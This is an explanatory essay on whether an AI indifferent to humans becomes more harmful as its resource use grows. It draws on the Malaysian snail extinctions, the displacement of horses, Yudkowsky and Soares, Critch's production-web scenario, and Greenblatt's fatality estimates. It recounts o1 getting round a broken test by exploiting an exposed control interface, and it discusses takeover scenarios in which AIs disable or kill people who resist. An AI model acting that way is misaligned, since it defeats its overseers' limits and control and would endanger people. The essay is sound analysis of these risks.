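# Does Indifference Stay Harmless as a Powerful Agent's Resource Footprint Grows?

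## What the question is and why other species are the test case

Many people who worry about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to pursue its own goals and, without hating anyone, take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. On this view, the danger comes from indifference and grows with AI's share of the world's resources. Other researchers think that an indifferent AI would mostly leave people alone, or that doing so would require it to give up so little that even the slightest goodwill would be enough. Nobody can run the experiment, but humans have already grown from small users of the Earth's resources into very large ones. They mostly neither liked nor disliked the millions of other species around them, and biologists have some record of what happened to those species.

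The tiny land snail *Plectostoma sciaphilum* lived on a single limestone hill, Bukit Panching, in the Malaysian state of Pahang. It died out in the mid-2000s when a cement company quarried the hill for limestone, according to the Mongabay news report *Cement company may have caused global extinction of 3 snail species* (2016). The conservationist Tony Whitten told Mongabay that most cement firms have no policy on species that live only on limestone, and that some probably do not know such species exist. In *A cybertaxonomic revision of the micro-landsnail genus Plectostoma Adam (Mollusca, Caenogastropoda, Diplommatinidae)* (2014), Liew, Vermeulen and colleagues examined 31 species of the snail's genus and rated ten as threatened and *P. sciaphilum* as extinct. One of the team named quarrying for cement as the main cause in Mongabay's *Newly discovered snails at risk of extinction* (2014).

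### Indifference, hostility and slight care

The snail suffered a side-effect harm, meaning harm that is neither the aim of an action nor a means to that aim. A rough test is whether the agent would have done just as well if the victim had been somewhere else. The quarry would have yielded the same cement if the snails had lived on another hill. Hunting deer for meat fails the test, because killing the deer is how the hunter gets the meat.

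Strict indifference means giving no weight at all, positive or negative, to what happens to another being. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, put this into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions and suppose that an agent scores each outcome by adding up its utility, a number for how much it values the result, region by region:

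U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i when Uᵢ is a constant. It then gives the same score to a valley full of people and to the same valley covered in solar panels. A hostile agent would score the valley higher with the people dead. An agent that cares slightly gives their survival a very small positive weight.

The difference between no care and very little care matters because an agent usually has to give up some resources or time to leave others able to live. A statement of the argument published by Econlib (2016) calls leaving people alive "an opportunity cost". An agent that cares slightly about others can accept a small loss to spare them, but a strictly indifferent agent would not accept any.

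Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this. Suppose that resources from region i would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and that collecting them eventually yields more resources than it uses, as a solar panel does with energy. Then every optimal plan includes collecting some resources from region i. This holds even if the agent cares about region i, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds Δuᵢ, the difference in value to the agent between the best and worst possible states of that region.

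Any action that brings in new resources satisfies the theorem, and that could include trading with the inhabitants or imposing a modest toll on them. So the theorem does not show that the agent takes everything, or that anyone dies. Those conclusions also require that the agent gains more by taking than by trading, and that the things worth taking include what the inhabitants need.

### Where the argument comes from

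The best-known sentence in this debate comes from a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Read literally, this is the deer hunter's kind of harm, since the AI would be after the bodies. The more serious worry is that AIs would take the resources people need to live. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that human survival requires scarce resources, and that AIs able to harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might find uses for it that served their goals better than keeping people alive.

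At about the same time, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had offered a general reason why a machine would seek so much. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that operate unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. His later example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

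In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which says that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom then used it in *Why We Need Friendly AI* to argue that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want the resources people depend on, and would treat people as a threat because it would recognise that they object to losing those resources. The loss of resources is a side effect, but disabling people so that they cannot interfere is a means to an end, and it need not grow with resource use. The motive for it is strongest while people can still interfere, which may be early, when the machine still uses few resources.

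The emphasis on indifference has since become standard. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that nearly all informed accounts of AI risk reject the story of a robot uprising, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue that catastrophe requires no hostility. The claim about resources is more disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine it and concluded that we should give no better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires would choose to acquire resources. Developers do not select an AI's desires at random, so this result leaves open what the systems they build would want.

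### What a footprint measures

An agent's footprint is the energy, land and matter that it uses or alters. Energy use is measured in watts (joules per second), land in square kilometres, and matter in tonnes, either as a stock or as a flow per year. These quantities do not convert neatly into one another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, or a little over 100 watts, and that the living matter on it stores on the order of 10⁸ joules. Burning all of that living matter would therefore yield about as much energy as the land receives from ten days of sunlight. Over time, an agent seeking energy would gain far more from holding the land and collecting its sunlight than from burning what grows there.

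At that rate, a gigawatt of sunlight, equal to the output of a large power station, falls on about nine square kilometres. Panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover more than forty square kilometres to deliver a gigawatt. A nuclear plant can supply the same power from a much smaller site, so power use alone is a poor guide to who loses their land.

It also matters whether a footprint is measured by its absolute size, its share of what exists, or how fast it grows. Gunung Kanthan, another Malaysian limestone hill with a quarry on it, covers 1.6 square kilometres, about five millionths of Malaysia's land, but according to Whitten it is the only place where three species of tree, three snails, a gecko and a spider live. The faster a footprint grows, the less time anyone has to notice, move or object. An economy that uses 1 per cent of a resource and doubles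 every year will be using half of it in under six years. At 3 per cent growth a year, that takes about 130 years.

### Four shapes the harm could take

The simplest possibility is that harm rises in proportion to footprint, so each additional square kilometre or gigawatt does about as much damage as the last. An agent with a small footprint would then do little harm, and the damage visible today would be a fair guide to later damage.

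Harm could instead stay near zero until the footprint cuts into resources that others need, and then climb steeply. A town can draw water from a river for centuries before one more canal lowers it below the level fish need to breed. If harm has this shape, a good record so far is poor evidence of safety, because the record would look just as good shortly before the threshold. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a threshold of this kind, though it depends more on the agent's power than on the size of its footprint. The agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

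Harm could also rise quickly at first and then level off, for two very different reasons. A richer agent may waste less, draw on places where nobody lives, and find restraint easier. Or the most vulnerable victims may already be gone. The number of losses per year looks the same in both cases, so one has to check whether the survivors are secure.

The last possibility is that total size matters much less than which resources the agent and its neighbours both need. Jaap Vermeulen, a specialist in limestone species, advised cement companies to leave small, isolated hills alone and to quarry hills that are larger or close to others. A company could then get its limestone without causing the extinctions, and a survey costs little compared with the investment in a new quarry. If harm works like this, agents with equal footprints should do very different amounts of it. This is reassuring only if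 the agent has some reason to choose the right hill, because a strictly indifferent agent would take whichever limestone is cheapest.

Overlap can produce the other three shapes, as simple arithmetic shows. In this example, others need a tenth of all land, and the comparison is between an agent that wants the same land as they do, one that takes land at random, and one that takes theirs last.

| Share of all land the agent takes | Loss to others if it wants the same land | Loss if it takes land at random | Loss if it takes theirs last |
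| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 50% |

In the table, losses in the same-land column rise and then level off, losses in the random column grow in proportion to the agent's share, and losses in the considerate-agent column begin only when its share passes 90 per cent. These are losses of land, and deaths need not be proportional to them. Careful placement can no longer prevent losses once the agent's share and the share others need add up to more than the whole, because the agent must then take some of the land they need.

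### What human expansion can and cannot test

Human expansion is the closest available case because it has most of the relevant features. People are far more capable than other species, which cannot stop them. Human use of land, energy and materials has grown enormously. Much of the harm was a side effect, and some of it is well documented. Whitten, for example, was confident about the lost Malaysian snails partly because people there have kept detailed records of limestone species since 1953.

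Still, the comparison misleads in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction.

People are not strictly indifferent to other species. When scientists found a new snail on Gunung Kanthan, they named it *Charopa lafargei* after Lafarge, the company quarrying the hill, hoping to shame it into saving the animal. Lafarge then began surveying nearby hills for the snail. Another snail in the same genus as the lost one, *Plectostoma siphonostomum*, is in no danger because several populations live inside national parks. People also depend on the living world for food and much else, which gives them a selfish reason not to wreck it. Machines that ran on sunlight or uranium might have no such reason. For both reasons, the human record probably understates what a strictly indifferent machine economy would do.

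But a snail confined to one hill is a poor stand-in for humanity. People live on every continent and adapt, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument for human extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere. People can also bargain and fight back. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) includes both abilities in a model of an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc that people own. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, but prefers trade to punished theft, so a credible threat of punishment is enough to make it pay for the zinc. If people cannot punish the AI but can flee to a rival one, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave. If they can do neither, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, because it wants their future output. The worst outcome occurs only if they can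 do neither and the AI is also short-sighted.

Snails never had any of these protections, which is a reason to expect people to fare better. But fleeing or withholding work gives people leverage over the AI only if what they produce is worth more to it than the land they occupy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to stop being true once a machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Resistance can also backfire, because it gives even an indifferent agent a motive to disarm people.

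The dispute has three main positions. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an indifferent agent becomes lethal as it grows, because it eventually has a use for everything people live on. A second camp answers that sparing humans would take so little of a vast machine economy's resources that even slight care would be reason enough to do it. A third doubts that a larger footprint has to mean more harm, since growth can draw on resources nobody else needs or use fewer resources per unit of output. The disagreement depends on whether an AI's concern for people would be exactly zero or merely tiny, and whether that concern would outweigh what the AI gives up by sparing them as unclaimed resources run out. It also depends on how far the machines' needs overlap with human ones, and whether people could still make taking their resources less worthwhile than trading for them.

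## The case that an indifferent agent becomes lethal as it grows

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most pessimistic of these positions. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it uses up the Earth in pursuit of some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. They do not claim complete certainty, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor could conceivably save the friend.

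### From wanting more to taking everything

The argument starts from Omohundro's and Bostrom's idea that resources help with almost any goal. This matters most for goals with no natural stopping point, such as proving as many theorems as possible, where a little more computing power always helps. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have few inborn drives about what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig giant pit mines because so many things they want contain metal. Software similarly needs chips, power stations and buildings.

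Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful machine could harvest the living world as well as the Sun. This is a reply to the many people who expect such a machine to leave the Earth alone and go to the asteroids or the Sun, which holds vastly more energy than the Earth's forests and farms. A resource is worth harvesting if it yields more than the harvesting uses up, even when a bigger one exists somewhere else. Extra energy early on also lets the machine work faster, which matters if it wants distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying some of them out of reach.

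So a strictly indifferent agent takes resource i whenever

bᵢ > cᵢ

where bᵢ is what the resource adds to the agent's goal and cᵢ is what the agent spends on getting it, including the expense of overcoming anyone who defends it. An agent that cared about the inhabitants would take the resource only if bᵢ > cᵢ + w·hᵢ, where hᵢ is the harm to them and w is the weight the agent gives to that harm. When w is zero, the harm drops out of the decision however large it is.

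Growth tends to lower cᵢ, because a larger and more advanced agent has better machines and people are less able to stop it. The benefit bᵢ may shrink too, since the billionth solar panel adds less than the first, but for an open-ended goal it never reaches zero. More and more resources therefore pass the test, eventually including the land, water and air that people depend on.

"It can harvest both" is true only of an agent with enough machines. A young machine economy with a limited number of robots does best to send them where they earn most and leave poorer sites alone for the time being. That may not protect people, because machines built on Earth start out here, and the cheapest land, ore and power for them may well be what people are already using.

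### Earth's share of the sunlight

"Effective accelerationists", who favour building AI as fast as possible, often claim that space is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky replied with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the whole Sun. The superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell to keep the Earth lit.

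The size of the hole follows from two lengths. The Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and orbits at a distance d of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Seen from the Sun it is a disc with area πR². The Sun's light spreads evenly over a sphere of radius d, which has area 4πd². The Earth therefore intercepts this fraction of the light:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (2.13 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky applies the fraction to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he would fund only about two billion things, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

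Yudkowsky's point is that being rich lets Arnault afford a gift but doesn't give him a motive to make one. He isn't claiming that Arnault never gives money away. If the superintelligence wanted people alive, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. This is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing food on farms takes far more than that.

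The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that if sparing the Earth means giving up only one part in two billion, even a tiny preference for sparing it would be enough to make the agent do so. The calculation shows that a strictly indifferent agent would not leave the hole, but it is not evidence that the agent would be strictly indifferent.

### Why trade might not save the weaker side

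Perhaps people could trade for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which an imaginary country, Freedonia, needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while another, Sylvania, needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If instead Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

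The law of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* states that both sides have to own themselves and be free to refuse. If one side can conquer the other, it has a third option, and Ricardo's arithmetic does not show that trade beats conquest. Yudkowsky mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that Europeans and Native Americans did trade. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because a profitable trade does not stop the stronger side from later finding seizure more profitable. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade adds no security for people who don't already have some guarantee against theft.

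Even if such guarantees exist and nobody steals anything, the weaker side can starve if its output is worth less than its upkeep. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) gives the example of a farmer with one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried for a mile), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both jobs, but it has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because ploughing an acre by horse means giving up only 5 ton-miles of hauling, while ploughing it by tractor means giving up 10. If the horse ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

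The horse is therefore worth whatever those 10 ton-miles earn. Suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep. It brings in $1 a day, so the farmer is 20 cents a day better off without it. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage determines only who should do which job, not whether the pay will cover anybody's food.

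### What happened to the horses

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much weight as one pulling a cart. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but people then needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Each new machine replaced horses at one task and made them more useful at others, until the internal combustion engine replaced them at nearly every task.

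Figures compiled by Kilby (2007) in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* show that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88 per cent, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) reported for the US Department of Agriculture that slaughter in federally inspected plants equalled only 6 per cent of the fall in numbers in 1940, rising to about 49 per cent in 1956. His annual figures for 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, against a fall of more than 11 million. Most of the decline must have come from farmers breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died.

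Horse numbers later recovered. An industry survey counted 9.2 million in 2003, and although other surveys found far fewer, Kilby judges that the population has grown steadily since the 1950s. Most of these horses are kept for recreation. Soares argues that some horses remained after they stopped being useful because some people like having them around. In his view, humans could survive in the same way only if somebody first managed to build an AI that liked having humans around.

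The horse comparison has a poor record as a forecast for people. The economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to warn of what machines would do to workers, and for a while the trend seemed to support him, but US unemployment has mostly stayed well below its 1982 peak. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) addresses the comparison as one of the most common objections to his view that AI will not make human labour worthless. He had argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate, because they differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and because better technology makes workers more productive. A person can use almost any new tool, including an AI, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. Tabarrok grants that high wages are not guaranteed.

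Whether better tools are enough depends on which kind of technology improves faster. In the discussion below the horse essay, its writer proposed a toy model in which total output Y comes partly from people working with machines and partly from machines working alone:

Y = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

Here L is human labour, K_h is the equipment people use, K_r is the fully automated equipment, and A_h and A_r measure how productive each way of working is. Investors put their money where it earns more, so as automation improves they move it out of equipment for people, and the wage ends up proportional to A_h(A_h/A_r)^((1−α)/α). If α is two-thirds, a traditional value, wages avoid falling only if A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r. If automation improves by 10 per cent a year and tools for people improve by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in about 35 years.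 Meanwhile, the owners of machines grow steadily richer, so whether people go hungry depends heavily on who owns the machines.

In one respect people could be worse off than the horses were. Tractors burned petrol, and as they replaced horses, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, though even that did not save the horses. AI systems need electricity, and if they get it by covering farmland with solar panels, people's food becomes more expensive while their work becomes less valuable. The economist Noah Smith is optimistic about human jobs, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that even he makes an exception if people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

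### Would anyone build an AI with unlimited wants?

This argument assumes that at least one powerful agent always wants more resources. An AI satisfied with a few gigawatts would leave the Sun alone, so why not build one like that?

Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or another company would carry on. Customers want AIs that can cure cancer, and he doubts that a system that gives up easily could do that.

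Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems makes AIs tenacious by default. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a test of its hacking skills, o1 had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of text, but the software had failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network and found that someone had left open a control interface on the machine running the test. It used this interface to start a new copy of the broken software with an instruction to print the secret. Yudkowsky compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything. Someone could write a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two, but it would not be simpler than the original.

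These examples show how hard a system will work at its task, but not whether it has goals beyond that task. A system can be ruthless in pursuing a goal that can be completed. o1 was trying to get one string of text, and Stockfish, though relentless at chess, has never tried to acquire a second computer.

Yudkowsky has two more technical arguments about the goal itself. One is that a "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, is not reliably safe, because building a second AI that pursues the goal without limit might count as good enough and might even take the least effort. The other is that training may give an AI a hundred different wants, of which only one has to be open-ended. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one was would be over 99 per cent. That figure depends on the 5 per cent, though, and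 nobody knows the real number.

The commercial argument seems the strongest of these, but it relies more on demand from customers and investors than on anything about the AI itself. Somebody will nearly always pay for more output, even if every AI involved would be content to stop.

### Power and perfect indifference

An agent with unlimited wants is dangerous only if it can act on them. Arnault might like to have his neighbours' houses, but the police would stop him from taking them. In Thompson's model of the AI that wants zinc, a credible threat of punishment was enough to make it pay. The sunlight example leaves out the stage at which such threats work, since the police could no longer deter an agent able to enclose the Sun.

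This premise is in some tension with the previous one. Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one has unlimited wants, but less likely that any one of them can overpower the rest. The AIs with limited wants might then restrain the one with unlimited wants. But they would do so for their own sake, and might not try to protect the people nearby. This is why Yudkowsky doesn't expect having many superintelligences to help if none of them cares about people.

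Soares also makes a version of Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument that a machine would see people as a threat. He says that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them forever. Such deaths would be a means to an end, so they don't show whether harm from side effects grows with an agent's footprint.

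The argument depends most on the premise of strict indifference. Soares says repeatedly that his essay covers only a truly indifferent AI, and that the case for expecting such an AI has to come from elsewhere. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

In the comments, however, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of people instead of keeping the originals, much as humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to their own taste, and he does not count that as survival. This argument differs from the one about sunlight because an agent that spends resources on imitation people has the means and the motive to spare somebody. The originals die because it cares about slightly the wrong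 thing. More power would not obviously make that mistake more likely, though it would make it harder to undo.

### Harm without a single culprit

Another version of the argument does not require a superintelligence with a plan. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web". Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and it works so well that it gradually replaces the managers. Firms that are slow to adopt it fall behind. Largely automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can operate without human input.

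For a long time people benefit from this. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and competition law is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who are better off than ever. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended to shut down and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies keep growing and use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

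Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, but the ending is always the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The pressure to produce more works the same way, so correcting or shutting down a single company changes little. In a faster version, automated organisations build factories that each build five more a day until their materials run out. At that rate one factory would become about sixty million in ten days if the materials lasted.

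*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the companies would go on feeding people for so long and then stop. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses produce food and housing because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because businesses need their work. Governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to keep the population alive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these arrangements have served people fairly well only because they needed people. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and fights the wars, businesses and governments lose that reason to provide for people, even if nobody has seized power.

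They distinguish "relative disempowerment" from "absolute disempowerment". In the first, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards zero. In the second, people can no longer afford the basics, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because so few customers are human that firms stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Entertainment might be almost free by then, since thinking would be cheap, while bread became a luxury. The first outcome does not necessarily lead to the second. People with a tiny share of an enormous economy could still eat well if they kept their property and food prices rose no faster than their income.

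*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes "unintentional omnicide", the death of all or nearly all people without anyone intending it. In this scenario, robots win legal rights, join the workforce and soon become the main buyers and producers of goods. In one region after another, farming is less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels. Pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, and most people starve.

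Farmland could tempt an indifferent agent because solar panels would get far more energy from it than people get from its crops. Roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland feeds one person, on the world average. With sunlight at 100 watts per square metre, panels covering that plot and converting a fifth of the light would deliver about 40 kilowatts, some 400 times what that person's body runs on. The comparison leaves out the cost of the panels and assumes that somebody wants the electricity. Deserts get plenty of sun too, so the fields would be at risk mainly once the better sites were full or too far from where the power was needed.

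Even this story includes deliberate harm. When some people protest violently, the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the other deaths are side effects, but they happen partly because the machines have already defeated the people who tried to prevent them.

The damage may also build up unevenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as non-linear, with small disruptions weakening society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If that is right, the harm has a threshold, just as one more canal can leave a river too low for fish to breed.

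### What the second version assumes

The production web scenario does not depend on any of the three premises behind the sunlight argument. No single AI has to want unlimited resources, because competition pushes firms to keep expanding regardless of what their managers or machines would prefer. No single AI has to be stronger than everyone else. The AIs also don't have to be strictly indifferent, because a firm that cares about people may not be able to afford to act on that care. Slight care therefore protects people less well in a competitive economy than under a single owner. A ruler of the whole Solar System could spare the Earth by giving up one part in two billion of its income, but a solar company that refuses to build on farmland might pay a tenth more for its sites than its rivals do and go bankrupt.

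This argument depends on several other premises instead. People's work has to lose most of its value. People also have to lose the income and political influence that would let them protect what they need without working, and the machines have to need the same land and water that people do. Most importantly, the argument requires that nobody manages to impose a rule on all the firms at once.

This last condition matters even if every AI faithfully serves its owners. Imagine a thousand firms, each owned by a different thousandth of the population. Each firm can gain 1 unit of profit by draining a shared river, which causes 5 units of harm spread evenly over everyone. Its shareholders gain 1 unit and bear only 0.005 units of the harm, so a firm that cares only about its shareholders drains the river. When every firm does this, the firms gain 1,000 units and people lose 5,000. Nearly everyone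 would vote for a law against it, which would put no firm at a disadvantage to its rivals. Critch similarly thinks that giving each AI a strong preference for human survival would help, but that reducing the competitive pressure itself is also necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would pass that law in time, because firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects fear of AI to set off protests, political movements and perhaps serious conflict well before the machines are in control, and he cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a new technology makes something possible but people decide whether to do it.

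People do resist in Critch's story and in the one he wrote with Tsimerman, but only after they have lost the power to resist effectively. Jedlička's objection is therefore mostly about timing. Resistance is easier early on, because firms still need workers and governments still need voters, but that is also when people are enjoying the cheap goods and have the least reason to resist. Unlike horses, people have the chance to object, and the second version of the argument depends on their waiting until it is too late.

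## The case that sparing humans costs too little to be skipped

Christiano's reply to Soares, that even a tiny preference for sparing people would be enough, depends on an AI gaining very little from killing everyone. In 2023 he guessed that the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. If the gain is that small, a tiny preference against people's survival would be just as decisive.

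For an AI, the main downside of sparing people is delay. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

A month's delay does lose some galaxies, as Soares says, and it is possible to estimate what share. A probe that leaves today at nearly the speed of light can eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away. A probe that leaves a year later falls about one light year short of that. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a year's delay costs the AI roughly this fraction of everything it could have reached:

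3 / (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in five billion for a year and one part in 60 billion for a month, which is within Christiano's range. The Earth's sunlight matters far less. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is a share of one star's light, and a patient AI with galaxies to collect would lose very little by giving up the whole star.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. At that rate, one part in 60 billion is about $1,700 a year for all of humanity. People already spend more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would spend that amount on much odder things, such as treating fictional characters well.

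He still thinks an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He considers the damage from rapid industrialisation, such as a ruined climate, both more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight. But he thinks conflict is more likely to kill people. Powerful AIs at war with one another might seize the resources people need to survive, and a weak AI might kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of defeating them. An AI might also be impatient, or want the Earth specifically for a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI that has no preference about people killing them for resources.

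### How Greenblatt builds his estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people a takeover would kill. If one happens, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about 50 per cent of the people now alive to die, averaged across the possible outcomes. He calls the notes low-effort and speculative.

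Greenblatt agrees with Soares about what strict indifference would lead to. If AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside reason to keep them alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He and Soares disagree about whether AIs would be strictly indifferent.

He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that people are spared on this account is therefore

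0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance to a much larger motive, one strong enough to command more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers his 20 per cent to about 15 per cent and brings the product to 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want a fast expansion at all, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

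He also puts the chance of extinction at 4 per cent from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and at 5 per cent from the takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone. Simply adding the three figures gives 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, mostly because of the takeover or the expansion. That adds 26 points and brings the expected share of people killed to roughly half.

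Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 15 per cent and Greenblatt's other numbers stay the same, the chance that people are spared falls from 72 per cent to 13 per cent.

### What the AI would be sparing

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. Of the options Greenblatt ranks, avoiding catastrophic damage to the planet takes the most resources, though he expects it to use less than a billionth of what the AI will eventually have. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take less. Keeping only uploads, meaning minds scanned from brains and run on computers, might take a trillionth or less.

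The shelters would delay the AI only briefly, because it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to house everyone, pause while it moved people inside, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. He thinks moving much of the growth into space to save the planet would probably add less than a year, and he is more confident that it would add less than three. By the estimate above, a patient AI would lose only about six parts in ten billion even from a three-year delay.

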